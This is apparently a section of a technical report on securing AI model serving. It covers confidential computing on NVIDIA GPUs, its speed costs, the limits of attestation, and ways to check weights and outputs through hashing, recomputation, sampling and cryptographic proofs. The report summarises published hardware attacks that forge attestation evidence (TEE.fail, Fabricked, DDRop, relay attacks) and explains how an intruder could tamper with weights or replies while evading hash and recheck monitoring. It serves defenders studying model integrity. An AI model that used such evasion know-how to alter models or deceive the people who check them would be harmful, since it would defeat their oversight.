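### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The main improvement since Hopper is in protecting several GPUs that work together, as large models require.

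| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted through bounce buffers | Bounce buffers, or encryption built into the link if the CPU supports it | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Largest protected group | Eight GPUs in one server | Eight GPUs in one server | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack |

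On Hopper, an operator can protect either a single GPU or all eight GPUs in a server. In the eight-GPU mode, data travels unencrypted over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. This data includes intermediate results of the model's calculations, so an attacker who could change it might be able to change the model's output. The attacker would probably need physical access to the server's internal connections.

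Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software allowed only one protected B200 for each virtual machine, but NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now also lists the B200 for multi-GPU use. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the GPU package, also encrypts traffic to those chips. NVIDIA has not described similar encryption for the high-bandwidth memory inside the package of the H100 or B200.

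The current generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, treats a whole rack as one protected system. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says attestation on this system can cover the network cards and the running workload as well as the CPUs and GPUs. Covering the network cards matters because attacks like the BlueField-3 bootkit target them, although checking only the card's firmware version might not reveal a bootkit that loads later.

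Protected mode on Hopper and Blackwell also blocks a path that a compromised network card could otherwise use. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA, which gives network cards direct access to GPU memory, as incompatible with confidential computing. Without it, communication between servers is slower.

### How much speed it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the best public measurements for Blackwell. It compares models running on one server with eight B200 GPUs, first with confidential computing on and then with it off, using the same disks and GPUs.

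| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, unmodified serving software | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, improved serving software | About 1%, and 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The calculations on the GPU were about as fast as before. The delays came from communication. Each command that the CPU sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, so the extra time for each step of text generation was roughly

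extra time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

One serving program sent about 185 commands per step, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without protection. Serving programs can avoid most of this delay by bundling commands. In a simplified test program, bundling all the commands in a step cut the running time in protected mode from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal time.

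The heavy loss for Qwen3-8B had a related cause. The software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step, but in protected mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A change to the software removed the wait.

Encryption between the GPUs caused most of the remaining slowdown. It reduced the speed of NVLink transfers by 10% to 18%, and small writes took about four times as long. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange more data. With replies of 256 tokens instead of 2,048, the slowdown on eight GPUs rose to about 14%. The low figures therefore apply to well-configured servers that generate fairly long replies.

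Loading a model also takes longer. In one test, transfers from the CPU to the GPU slowed from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second, though another test on the same server reached about 10. At these slower speeds, sending 50 gigabytes of weights to a GPU would take 5 to 14 seconds instead of about one. The weights are loaded only when the serving program starts. Attestation usually runs only then too, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

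NVIDIA measured similar losses on the newer B300. Throughput for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts. The average loss was about 4%, and only two of the 14 results reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. NVIDIA promises near-native speed for Vera Rubin without giving comparable measurements.

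These slowdowns are small enough that speed alone is a weak reason to leave the protection off when serving a model. They matter more for training and for operators who rely on GPUDirect RDMA.

### What AMD, Google and the large clouds offer

AMD's server CPUs can provide the confidential virtual machine for an NVIDIA GPU, as they did in Gu and colleagues' tests. AMD's SEV-TIO technology gives approved devices direct access to a confidential virtual machine's memory, without bounce buffers.

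Google Cloud rents confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which uses isolation and attestation to protect requests to Gemini models running on Google's TPU chips.

Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius are among the providers adopting NVIDIA's version, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. These providers may still run many of their GPUs in the normal mode, so a customer who wants the protection has to choose it and then check the attestation reports.

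## What a valid attestation report does not show

A valid report shows which chips a server has and what those chips loaded when they started, but not that the model in memory is still unchanged or that its answers are correct. It can also be a forgery. In 2025 researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract a signing key from an Intel server. They then forged reports for a machine with no protection and passed off another computer's GPU report as their own.

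| What a user may want to know | Evidence that supports it | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | Certificates that link the report's key to NVIDIA, Intel or AMD | A stolen signing key, or a chip that someone altered during design or manufacture |
| The firmware is approved | Hashes that match the vendor's reference values | A bug in the approved firmware, or a malicious version that the vendor signed |
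| The driver is approved | The CPU's measurements of the virtual machine's software | A forged CPU report, or an intruder who took over the driver after it loaded |
| The server loaded the intended model | A hash of the weights, calculated by measured software | Software that skipped the check, or an approved list that still includes an old model |
| The model is unchanged now | No direct evidence, only the isolation that the chips enforce | A bug or a physical attack that let someone change memory after the check |
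| The answers are correct | No direct evidence | Faulty code, altered settings, or a backdoor in the original weights |
| The machine is in a particular data centre | Nothing in a standard report; the machine's owner can add a certificate | A relayed connection, or a machine that moved after the owner registered it |

### Why a new report can contain old measurements

According to Asad and Grunseid, the CPU's measurement covers the software that the virtual machine loads at launch. Suppose a virtual machine starts at 9:00 and passes attestation at 9:05. At 11:00 an intruder exploits a bug in the serving program and changes some weights. At noon the customer asks for another report and sends a new nonce. The CPU measured the software only once, so it signs the hashes from 9:00 again. The nonce proves that the signature is new, but the report doesn't reveal the changed weights because its measurements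 are three hours old.

Software can add later hashes to Intel's running record, but an intruder has no reason to record their own change. Repeating the check can still reveal that a server has restarted with different software or that the vendor has revoked a certificate. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that keeps checking its servers throughout their working life for similar reasons.

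A valid attestation report does not show that the approved software is free of bugs. For example, a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of NVIDIA's Triton server would have passed attestation both before and after Wiz found the flaws, because its hash matched the expected one. Even after a patch is available, the key service will keep releasing the weights to the old version until the model's owner removes it from the approved list.

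The CPU's protection can also have flaws, and Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies that found them in AMD's or Intel's confidential virtual machines. The University of Toronto team used Rowhammer to rewrite a GPU's page tables. The same technique could in principle change memory after a valid report, though nobody has shown this on a GPU in confidential-computing mode.

### From a genuine GPU to a correct answer

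The GPU's report covers only the GPU, so two servers with identical GPU reports could be running different models, or the same model with different weights. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, uses the report to confirm that the GPU is a genuine Hopper in confidential-computing mode. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large models, uses it to confirm the GPU's configuration.

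Evidence about the driver, the serving program and the weights has to come from the CPU side. The GPU's report identifies a driver version, but most of the driver runs on the CPU, where the GPU cannot measure it. The virtual machine also needs checking, because the host's hypervisor creates it and a hostile hypervisor could start one with altered software. This would change the measurement, but only a customer who knows the correct value would notice.

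A correct hash of the weights identifies the model but doesn't show that it is safe. If the publisher's file contains a backdoor, every exact copy will have both the backdoor and the approved hash. The code that runs the model can also contain accidental bugs, such as the compiler bug that made Claude drop its most probable token. On an attested server, a bug like this would be part of the approved image, so the report would still be valid even if the answers were wrong. Only checking the answers, for example by recomputing some of them elsewhere, tests for such errors directly.

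### Commands and signals outside the encryption

Even when the server works as designed, the host can see and change some of the traffic between CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues identified six paths for this traffic on a single H100 and examined how NVIDIA protects each one.

| Traffic | What they found | What a hostile host might do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Encrypted contents, but unprotected queue information | Reorder, repeat or omit commands |
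| Data that the GSP moves | Encrypted, but large transfers take noticeably longer | Estimate how much data moved |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted, but the position of the newest report is visible | Learn that a fault occurred |
| Memory-management commands | Mostly encrypted, but SEC2's own queue is unprotected | Point SEC2 at other commands, which its signature check should reject |
| Commands to erase freed memory | Signed but readable, with unprotected completion signals | Watch the erasing, or tamper with the signal that it has finished |
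| CUDA programs, weights and other user data | Closed-source software, so they could not assess the protection | Unknown |

On the first path, the driver puts encrypted commands in the numbered slots of a queue in shared memory. Two unencrypted pointers show which slot to read next and which to write next. The host doesn't have the key, so it cannot read a command or forge a new one, but it can change the pointers. If it moves the read pointer from slot 4 to slot 6, the GSP may never read the command in slot 5.

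Gu and colleagues concluded that this might partly undermine the integrity of the GPU's operations, but they did not report using it to change a model's answers. These commands manage the GPU's resources and don't contain the weights, so leaving one out would probably cause a fault more often than a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The attacker would also have to guess what an encrypted command does, although its length gives a clue. This is a real weakness in the design, but it gives an attacker much less control than writing to the weights would.

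The sixth path carries the weights and the code of the library routines, so it matters more for a model, but it is also the least well understood. The team saw the user-mode driver fetch the keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, which suggests that the driver encrypts and signs at least some of this traffic. They could not confirm that it protects everything that needs protection. They describe their account of how the path should work as reasoned speculation.

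The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information as well as the commands. A more thorough remedy is to let an approved GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. The software would then no longer have to decide which items to encrypt before placing them in shared memory. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for encrypting the link and authenticating devices, but more software support is still needed.

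### NVIDIA decides what counts as correct

NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware and publishes the reference values, so a match shows only that the GPU loaded what NVIDIA released. If an intruder in NVIDIA's build system added a backdoor before the company signed a release, the reference value would be the hash of the backdoored version, and every GPU that loaded it would pass attestation.

Customers can keep their own copies of the expected hashes and compare them with each other's. This might reveal a special version that the vendor made for one victim, but it would not reveal a malicious version that went to everyone. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the firmware to look for such a version.

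According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the CPU vendor knows the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. The vendor, or a dishonest employee or thief with access to those secrets, could presumably sign false reports. NVIDIA says that it destroys its copies of the GPU's private key, but customers cannot verify this.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that identifies a GPU by small differences in its memory timing, so it needs no vendor key. An ordinary customer can run the test on a consumer Blackwell card. Such a test can show that a customer has the same card as before, but not what firmware the card is running.

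### How TEE.fail produced false evidence

The most serious attack on GPU attestation so far broke the CPU's memory encryption, not the GPU. The rest of the evidence depends on that encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed the attack in October 2025 and summarise it in *Poster: TEE.fail* (2026).

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt main memory deterministically. With the key K, the address a and the data m, the memory holds

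C = E(K, a, m)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated data without being able to read it. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, the observer sees only two encrypted values, and once they know what one stands for, they can read every later answer. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to recover an Intel signing key after watching the processor sign a single report.

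The researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, to watch the memory. They spent under $1,000 on second-hand parts and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which anyone who owns the machine has.

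The key came from a server that Intel's system reported as fully up to date. The researchers could use the key to sign a report describing any virtual machine, including one with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues also defeated the GPU's attestation, which relies on the CPU's report to show that the software checking the GPU is genuine. They forged the CPU's report, so they did not need to run that software, and then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. They tested this on Dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers in confidential virtual machines. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

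An operator who did this could change the model's weights freely on an ordinary server, and the customer would still see valid evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the signed CPU report. This prevents an attacker from swapping GPU reports later, but it cannot stop an attacker who signs the CPU report themselves.

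Protecting the signing key better would not fully solve the problem, because the team also extracted an application's own secret key directly from protected memory on an Intel machine. They also recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software.

### Vendors' replies and later attacks

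AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists recent Xeon server processors as affected and repeats that the company considers such attacks out of scope. Intel had taken the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks that used interposers on older DDR4 memory. However, some service providers sell confidential computing as a way to avoid having to trust the machine's owner, who has physical access.

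New attacks have followed:

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment and control of the host | Stolen Intel key and forged reports | Out of scope |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host and its motherboard firmware | Full access to AMD confidential virtual machines, and forged reports | Firmware updates |
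| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access, $159 of parts and control of the host | Access to protected memory and a forged launch measurement on Intel TDX | Out of scope |

Fabricked is the most worrying of the three for a remote attack because it needs no physical access to the server. The motherboard's firmware helps configure how AMD's processors route memory traffic, and AMD's design assumes that this firmware may be hostile. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, malicious firmware could stop the table that controls access to protected memory from reaching memory. The processor still reported that the protection was on. The attack worked every time on Zen 5, and AMD also issued updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

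AMD could fix Fabricked because the flaw was in firmware. Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with each security update, so in principle a customer who doesn't trust the host to install such a fix can reject reports from older firmware.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes selected writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption does not show whether data is current. Present server designs from Intel and AMD lack freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is current, and no simple software patch can fix this.

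The researchers used DDRop to forge evidence without stealing a key. They started their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor, and then overwrote the processor's record of the loaded software with the hash of a legitimate workload. When the virtual machine requested a report, the processor signed the false hash. The attack works even with Intel's stronger memory-integrity setting.

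With the default setting, they could also attack someone else's virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on the virtual machine's debug mode, which let the host read its memory. The debugging interface can also write, so a host could presumably change the victim's data too. The virtual machine's attestation status did not change during the attack. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported that the effect on AMD's technology is more limited.

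Intel's earlier SGX protection for personal computers had better memory encryption, which varied with each write and so resisted attacks that look for repeats in the encrypted data. Intel gave this up on servers to expand the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

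These interposers fit into the slots for ordinary memory modules, so they cannot reach the high-bandwidth memory inside a data-centre GPU's package. The weights are still exposed while the virtual machine holds them in main memory, before it encrypts them for the GPU.

### Which machine answered, and where it is

A genuine report can come from the wrong machine. In the designs described earlier, the CPU's report includes a new public key. This shows that the matching private key belongs to a protected virtual machine with the expected software, but not that the virtual machine is the provider's. An attacker could run the same software on their own compromised machine and divert customers to it.

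In July 2026 a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that none of the seven methods they tested for linking attestation to an encrypted connection prevented an attacker from relaying evidence, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A customer could verify a legitimate server but end up encrypting data for a malicious one. The weakness affected real systems, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

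A relay can be hard to notice because the genuine service still answers. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads each request and forwards it to the real server. The attacker could presumably also edit the replies. The paper's defence, TLSLatch, attests the temporary key that the server creates for each connection and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It works without changes to existing applications.

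A valid report does not show where a machine is, which matters because of physical attacks. Flashbots, a company that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that an operator could produce a valid report from a server in a basement. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that reports include a unique identifier that the manufacturer gives the processor. This is a useful starting point, because a trusted organisation can sign a list of the processors it owns, and customers can reject all others.

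Several schemes build on this idea:

| Scheme | How it links a server to an organisation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | The processor signs reports with a key that AMD assigns to a cloud provider | AMD only, and in practice only for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs a certificate for the machine's identifier | Intel only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The CPU's report links to a separate security module that the cloud provider has certified | Relies on that module, which can have flaws of its own |
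| TEE Anchor | Any organisation signs the processor's identifier | The customer has to trust the organisation's physical security |

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposed the third scheme to stop an attacker from combining evidence from different machines. That scheme's checks take 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to Sakurai. Sakurai's own scheme, TEE Anchor, added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. TEE Anchor should also limit the damage from a stolen key like the one that TEE.fail extracted, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, and that processor would not be on the organisation's list.

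The large cloud providers already offer part of this. Rezabek (2026) notes that Google signs certificates for the virtual security modules in its cloud, and Microsoft Azure has a service that checks attestation evidence and issues its own tokens.

All these schemes rely on the organisation's assurance that nobody has tampered with its machines. An employee with a key to the server room could still install an interposer, and a stolen or sold machine stays on the list until the organisation removes it.

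### When a healthy GPU fails

Attestation can also fail on a GPU that has not been compromised. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently turns off a faulty memory channel so that the card can stay in service. The repair changes the GPU's fuses, which changes its measurements. Five driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, did not allow for this change, so attestation failed on repaired cards with a mismatch. Version 550.127.05 fixed the problem.

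Such failures can obscure a real attack. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs, of which 30 have repaired memory and one has altered firmware. With an affected driver, 31 GPUs fail attestation, but only one is dangerous. A team that has traced several failures to harmless repairs may start to manually mark GPUs as ready, which NVIDIA's software allows.

NVIDIA advises operators to upgrade and refers them to its notice if attestation fails before they do. Upgrading first is a safer way to tell the two cases apart, because a repaired card should pass with the new driver. If the card still fails, the operator needs another explanation. The operator again depends on NVIDIA, because only NVIDIA can say which changed measurements are harmless.

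### What an attacker now has to do

These gaps are serious, but an attacker doesn't need them on a server without attestation. An intruder who controls the host or a network card like the one in Eclypsium's demonstration may be able to change the weights without opening the server, stealing a signing key or finding a new processor flaw.

Confidential computing blocks these direct routes, and attestation gives the customer evidence that it is on. If the intruder turns it off or substitutes an altered driver, the attestation check fails. Without that check, the customer would see only a model that appears to work normally.

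A remote intruder then has only harder options. They can look for a bug in the approved software, attack the processor's firmware as Fabricked did, or break into the systems that build the software and release the keys. Defenders can patch the bugs and require the patched versions. They can also add protection to the build and key-release systems, which are far fewer in number than the servers.

An attacker with an interposer needs physical access to the server as well as control of the host. In a guarded data centre, the attacker must get past locks, cameras and colleagues, and leave a device in the server that an inspection could find. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory, which made them easier to detect. DDRop takes minutes to install and works at full speed, so defenders are losing that advantage.

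How much protection attestation adds depends on who owns the machine. It protects well against a remote intruder on a well-guarded cloud server, as long as the operator keeps the firmware up to date, but poorly against an unknown seller of GPU time who has the server at home. A seller who extracts one key from that server can sign false reports for any number of machines until the vendor revokes the key or customers accept only processors from a list they trust.

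## Checking the weights and the computation directly

To check whether a running model is intact, an operator can hash its weights in GPU memory, recompute some replies on another machine, or attach a cryptographic proof to each reply. Hashing probably takes about a second per GPU, but an intruder who controls the server can fake the result. Recomputing a reply detects most of the serious changes an attacker could make to it. However, an operator who rechecks 1% of replies has a 97% chance of missing an attacker who altered three of them. Proofs don't require anyone to trust the server, but they take roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as running the model.

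### Hashing the weights in GPU memory

GPUs can hash large amounts of data quickly by building a Merkle tree. The program divides the weights into blocks and hashes each block separately. It then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, remains. With four blocks A, B, C and D and a hash function H, the root is

H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

Changing one bit in block C changes H(C), the value for the pair C and D, and the root. The values for A and B stay the same, so an operator who kept the whole tree can trace the mismatch to block C. Fifty gigabytes of weights contain about 6 million blocks of 8,192 bytes, but finding a changed one takes only 23 steps. Thousands of GPU threads can hash different blocks at once, whereas an ordinary file hash processes the data in sequence.

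Gan and Ghodsi built such a program in *Sentry* (2025), which is unrelated to NVIDIA's product of the same name. On an RTX A6000, its fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The largest model they tested, with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on the CPU, so at the best speed-up it would take about a tenth of a second on the GPU. The program needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for this 8.6-gigabyte model because it read the weights in place.

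If that speed held for 50 gigabytes, one check would take a little over half a second. Repeating it every 30 seconds would use about 2% of the GPU's time. These are the author's rough estimates.

The operator also needs a correct value to compare with. The publisher's file hash doesn't match the loaded weights, but the operator can get a correct value by loading the model the same way on a clean machine and recording the root for each GPU. Gan and Ghodsi got identical hashes on four types of GPU, so the clean machine doesn't need the same type of GPU.

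Gan and Ghodsi designed their program to catch tampering before the weights reach the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose repeating the check while the model is in use. Their threat model includes malicious devices that change GPU memory by DMA, as a compromised network card might. They say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the GPU takes seconds instead of minutes. But their sample code checks the model file, not the weights in use. It reads the file, hashes those bytes on the GPU, and then reads the file from disk again to load the model.

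Repeated checks also leave gaps. An intruder who knows that the check runs every 30 seconds could change some weights just after one check and restore them before the next. Checking at random times makes this riskier for the intruder.

### What a correct hash can miss

An intruder who has changed the weights and controls the driver or the serving program can make the hashing program return the expected value without hashing anything. The operator can make this harder by sending a new nonce for the program to include in the hash. But the intruder could keep a clean copy of the weights in main memory and hash that copy while the GPU uses the altered weights.

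The hashing program therefore needs protection from the software it is checking. Spoczynski and Melara want to run it inside a confidential virtual machine with a protected link to the GPU. They assume the GPU itself is sound, and they expect future hardware to make tamper-proof checking possible. Attestation would show the operator which hashing program the virtual machine loaded, but an intruder could still exploit a bug in that program later.

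Even an honest hash of the weights reveals nothing about changes elsewhere, such as an altered cuBLAS routine, system prompt or sampling setting.

### Recomputing replies on another machine

All these changes affect the replies, so the operator can check the replies for signs of them. The gateway saves the prompt, the settings, the random seed and the reply. A second machine with clean weights and software then processes the prompt and reply together and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this check is often three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the machine can process many tokens at once.

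The second machine should share as little as possible with the first. If both use the same altered compiler, they will produce the same wrong answer. The second machine also has to use the approved system prompt, and the intruder must not be able to edit the saved replies.

Two honest machines can still disagree, because the order of additions affects rounding, as some of the compiler backdoors showed. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

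(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

The order of arithmetic operations on a server depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Changing the order causes tiny rounding differences, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, these can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different replies when given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off.

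Deterministic kernels are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order however busy the server is, so they give identical results every time with the same model, software and type of GPU. The operator can then require an exact match and treat even one different token as evidence that something is wrong. An operator with several types of GPU or different serving programs has to allow for rounding differences.

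### Telling rounding from tampering

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token is from the one the second machine would have picked. Many serving programs choose the token with the highest value of

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is a random number generated from the seed. The second machine uses the same seed, so it gets the same random numbers. For example, its highest value might be 7.31, for "hospital". If the reply contains "clinic", at 7.29, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the reply contains "home", at 4.10, the gap is 3.21, far too large for ordinary rounding.

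The team tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights and generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The team then made deliberate changes and measured how well the test detected them with false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches. It detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing intermediate results with 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model running on a mixture of GPU types, the standard test could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

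Another experiment was closer to deliberate tampering. For 1% of tokens, a modified program chose at random from the 2 or 32 most likely tokens, regardless of the model's scores. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On the noisier Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the gaps missed the two-token version, but methods that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected it.

An attacker who changes one fact would probably also leave only a few large gaps. The second machine reads the altered reply as it goes, so the words after a false one may look normal. An operator should therefore check the largest gap in each reply as well as the average. The attacker could shrink that gap by choosing a false word that is already fairly likely under the clean model.

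Other methods compare the model's internal signals, or activations. In TOPLOC, the server records the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, and the second machine recalculates them and allows for small differences. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that TOPLOC can detect changes to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC missed minor changes such as quantisation when using its single standard threshold. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations into a short list of numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that both machines know. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data than existing methods.

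However, matching activations show only that the right model processed the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest server could write any text, then run the genuine model over it and submit the matching activations. An intruder who rewrites replies could do the same. Token-DiFR resists this better because it checks each token choice.

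*TAO* (2025) describes a way to find the cause when two machines give different results. The method estimates how much rounding error each operation can produce, then narrows the discrepancy to a single operation to check. It added about 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B.

Customers of closed models can't use most of these checks themselves. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains that the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and, for Token-DiFR, the random seed. The operator has all of these, so recomputation works better for a company looking for intruders on its own servers than for a customer who distrusts the company.

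### How many replies to recheck

Rechecking every reply would be expensive, so an operator would probably choose a random sample. If the operator rechecks a fraction p of replies and an attacker has altered k of them, the chance of missing every altered reply is

(1 − p)^k

| Altered replies | 1% rechecked | 10% rechecked | 50% rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 13% |
| 30 | 74% | 4% | Almost zero |
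| 300 | 5% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

A small sample is therefore enough to find a change that affects many users. An attack like PrisonBreak, which removes most of a model's refusals, would soon alter hundreds of replies on a busy service. But if the attacker targeted one user and altered three replies, the operator would have to recheck 63% of all replies for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the three.

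The formula applies only if a recheck always detects an altered reply. If it does so only half the time, the chance of missing all 300 altered replies at a 1% sampling rate rises from 5% to 22%. False alarms also make altered replies harder to identify. A service that sends a million replies a day and rechecks 10,000 of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per reply, would get about 100 false alarms a day. If one of the targeted user's three replies were in the sample, the operator would still have to distinguish it from those false alarms.

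Operators can improve their chances of finding the change by rechecking more of the replies that matter most, such as medical advice or replies to likely targets of an attack. They could also let users request a recheck of an important reply, so that finding the change no longer depends on a random sample. They should choose the sample after sending the replies, on a machine that the intruder does not control. Otherwise the intruder could alter only the replies that nobody will check.

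### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Another approach is to check the matrix multiplications as they happen. Take an input X and weights W, with semicolons separating the rows:

X = (1 2; 3 4), W = (5 6; 7 8), Y = XW = (19 22; 43 50)

The columns of X add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by W gives (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8), or (62, 72). The columns of Y also add up to 62 and 72, so the result passes. If a fault turns the 43 into 44, the first column adds up to 63 and the check fails. A similar check on the rows would fail for the second row, and the row and column together locate the error. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the column check takes less than 0.1% as many operations as the multiplication.

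Simple sums catch accidental errors well, but an attacker can get around them. The false result (20 21; 42 51) has the correct row and column sums, although all four numbers are wrong. This is much harder to do if the checker uses a secret random list of numbers, r, and compares X(Wr) with Yr, a test known as Freivalds' algorithm. With r = (1, 3), Wr is (23, 31) and X(Wr) is (85, 193). For the true Y, Yr is also (85, 193), but for the false one it is (83, 195).

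If the operator calculates Wr from the clean file and stores it safely, the same test can also detect altered weights, because the server would multiply X by the altered weights while the stored value would reflect the original ones. The test could still miss a change small enough to fall within the tolerance for rounding, and it covers only matrix multiplication, not the choice of token. It also works only if the intruder cannot read r or alter the program that runs the test.

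### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Proofs of inference also use random checks, but they let someone without the weights check the whole calculation. They generally work as follows:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short value, such as the root of a Merkle tree, that fixes them.
2. After the model replies, a program called the prover commits to the intermediate results of the calculation.
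3. Both sides derive random numbers by hashing these commitments, so the prover cannot choose them freely.
4. The prover uses the random numbers to combine the intermediate results into a much smaller set of equations.
5. The customer checks these equations on an ordinary processor. If the prover got any step wrong, they will almost certainly fail.

Solberg (2026) calculates in *Sable* that a false proof has about a 1 in 10^31 chance of passing the interactive version of his system. The proof does not rely on any assumption about the hardware. If an intruder altered a reply by changing the weights, cuBLAS or the GPU's firmware, the operator could not produce a valid proof for that reply.

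A proof needs one exact result for every step, so these systems use whole numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic. They also calculate modulo a prime number, which means they divide by the prime and keep only the remainder. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 4 equals 5, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5. A dishonest prover could therefore pass off 5 as the true product. Solberg prevents this by keeping every relevant value below his prime, which is about 2.1 billion.

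Anthropic released the proof system FlashProve in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its computational overhead on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The table compares FlashProve with Sable and with the older zkLLM, whose figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

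| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Computing compared with running the model | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds | Not given | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | About 72 to 94 times | 18.8 megabytes | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | About 141 megabytes | 19 seconds |

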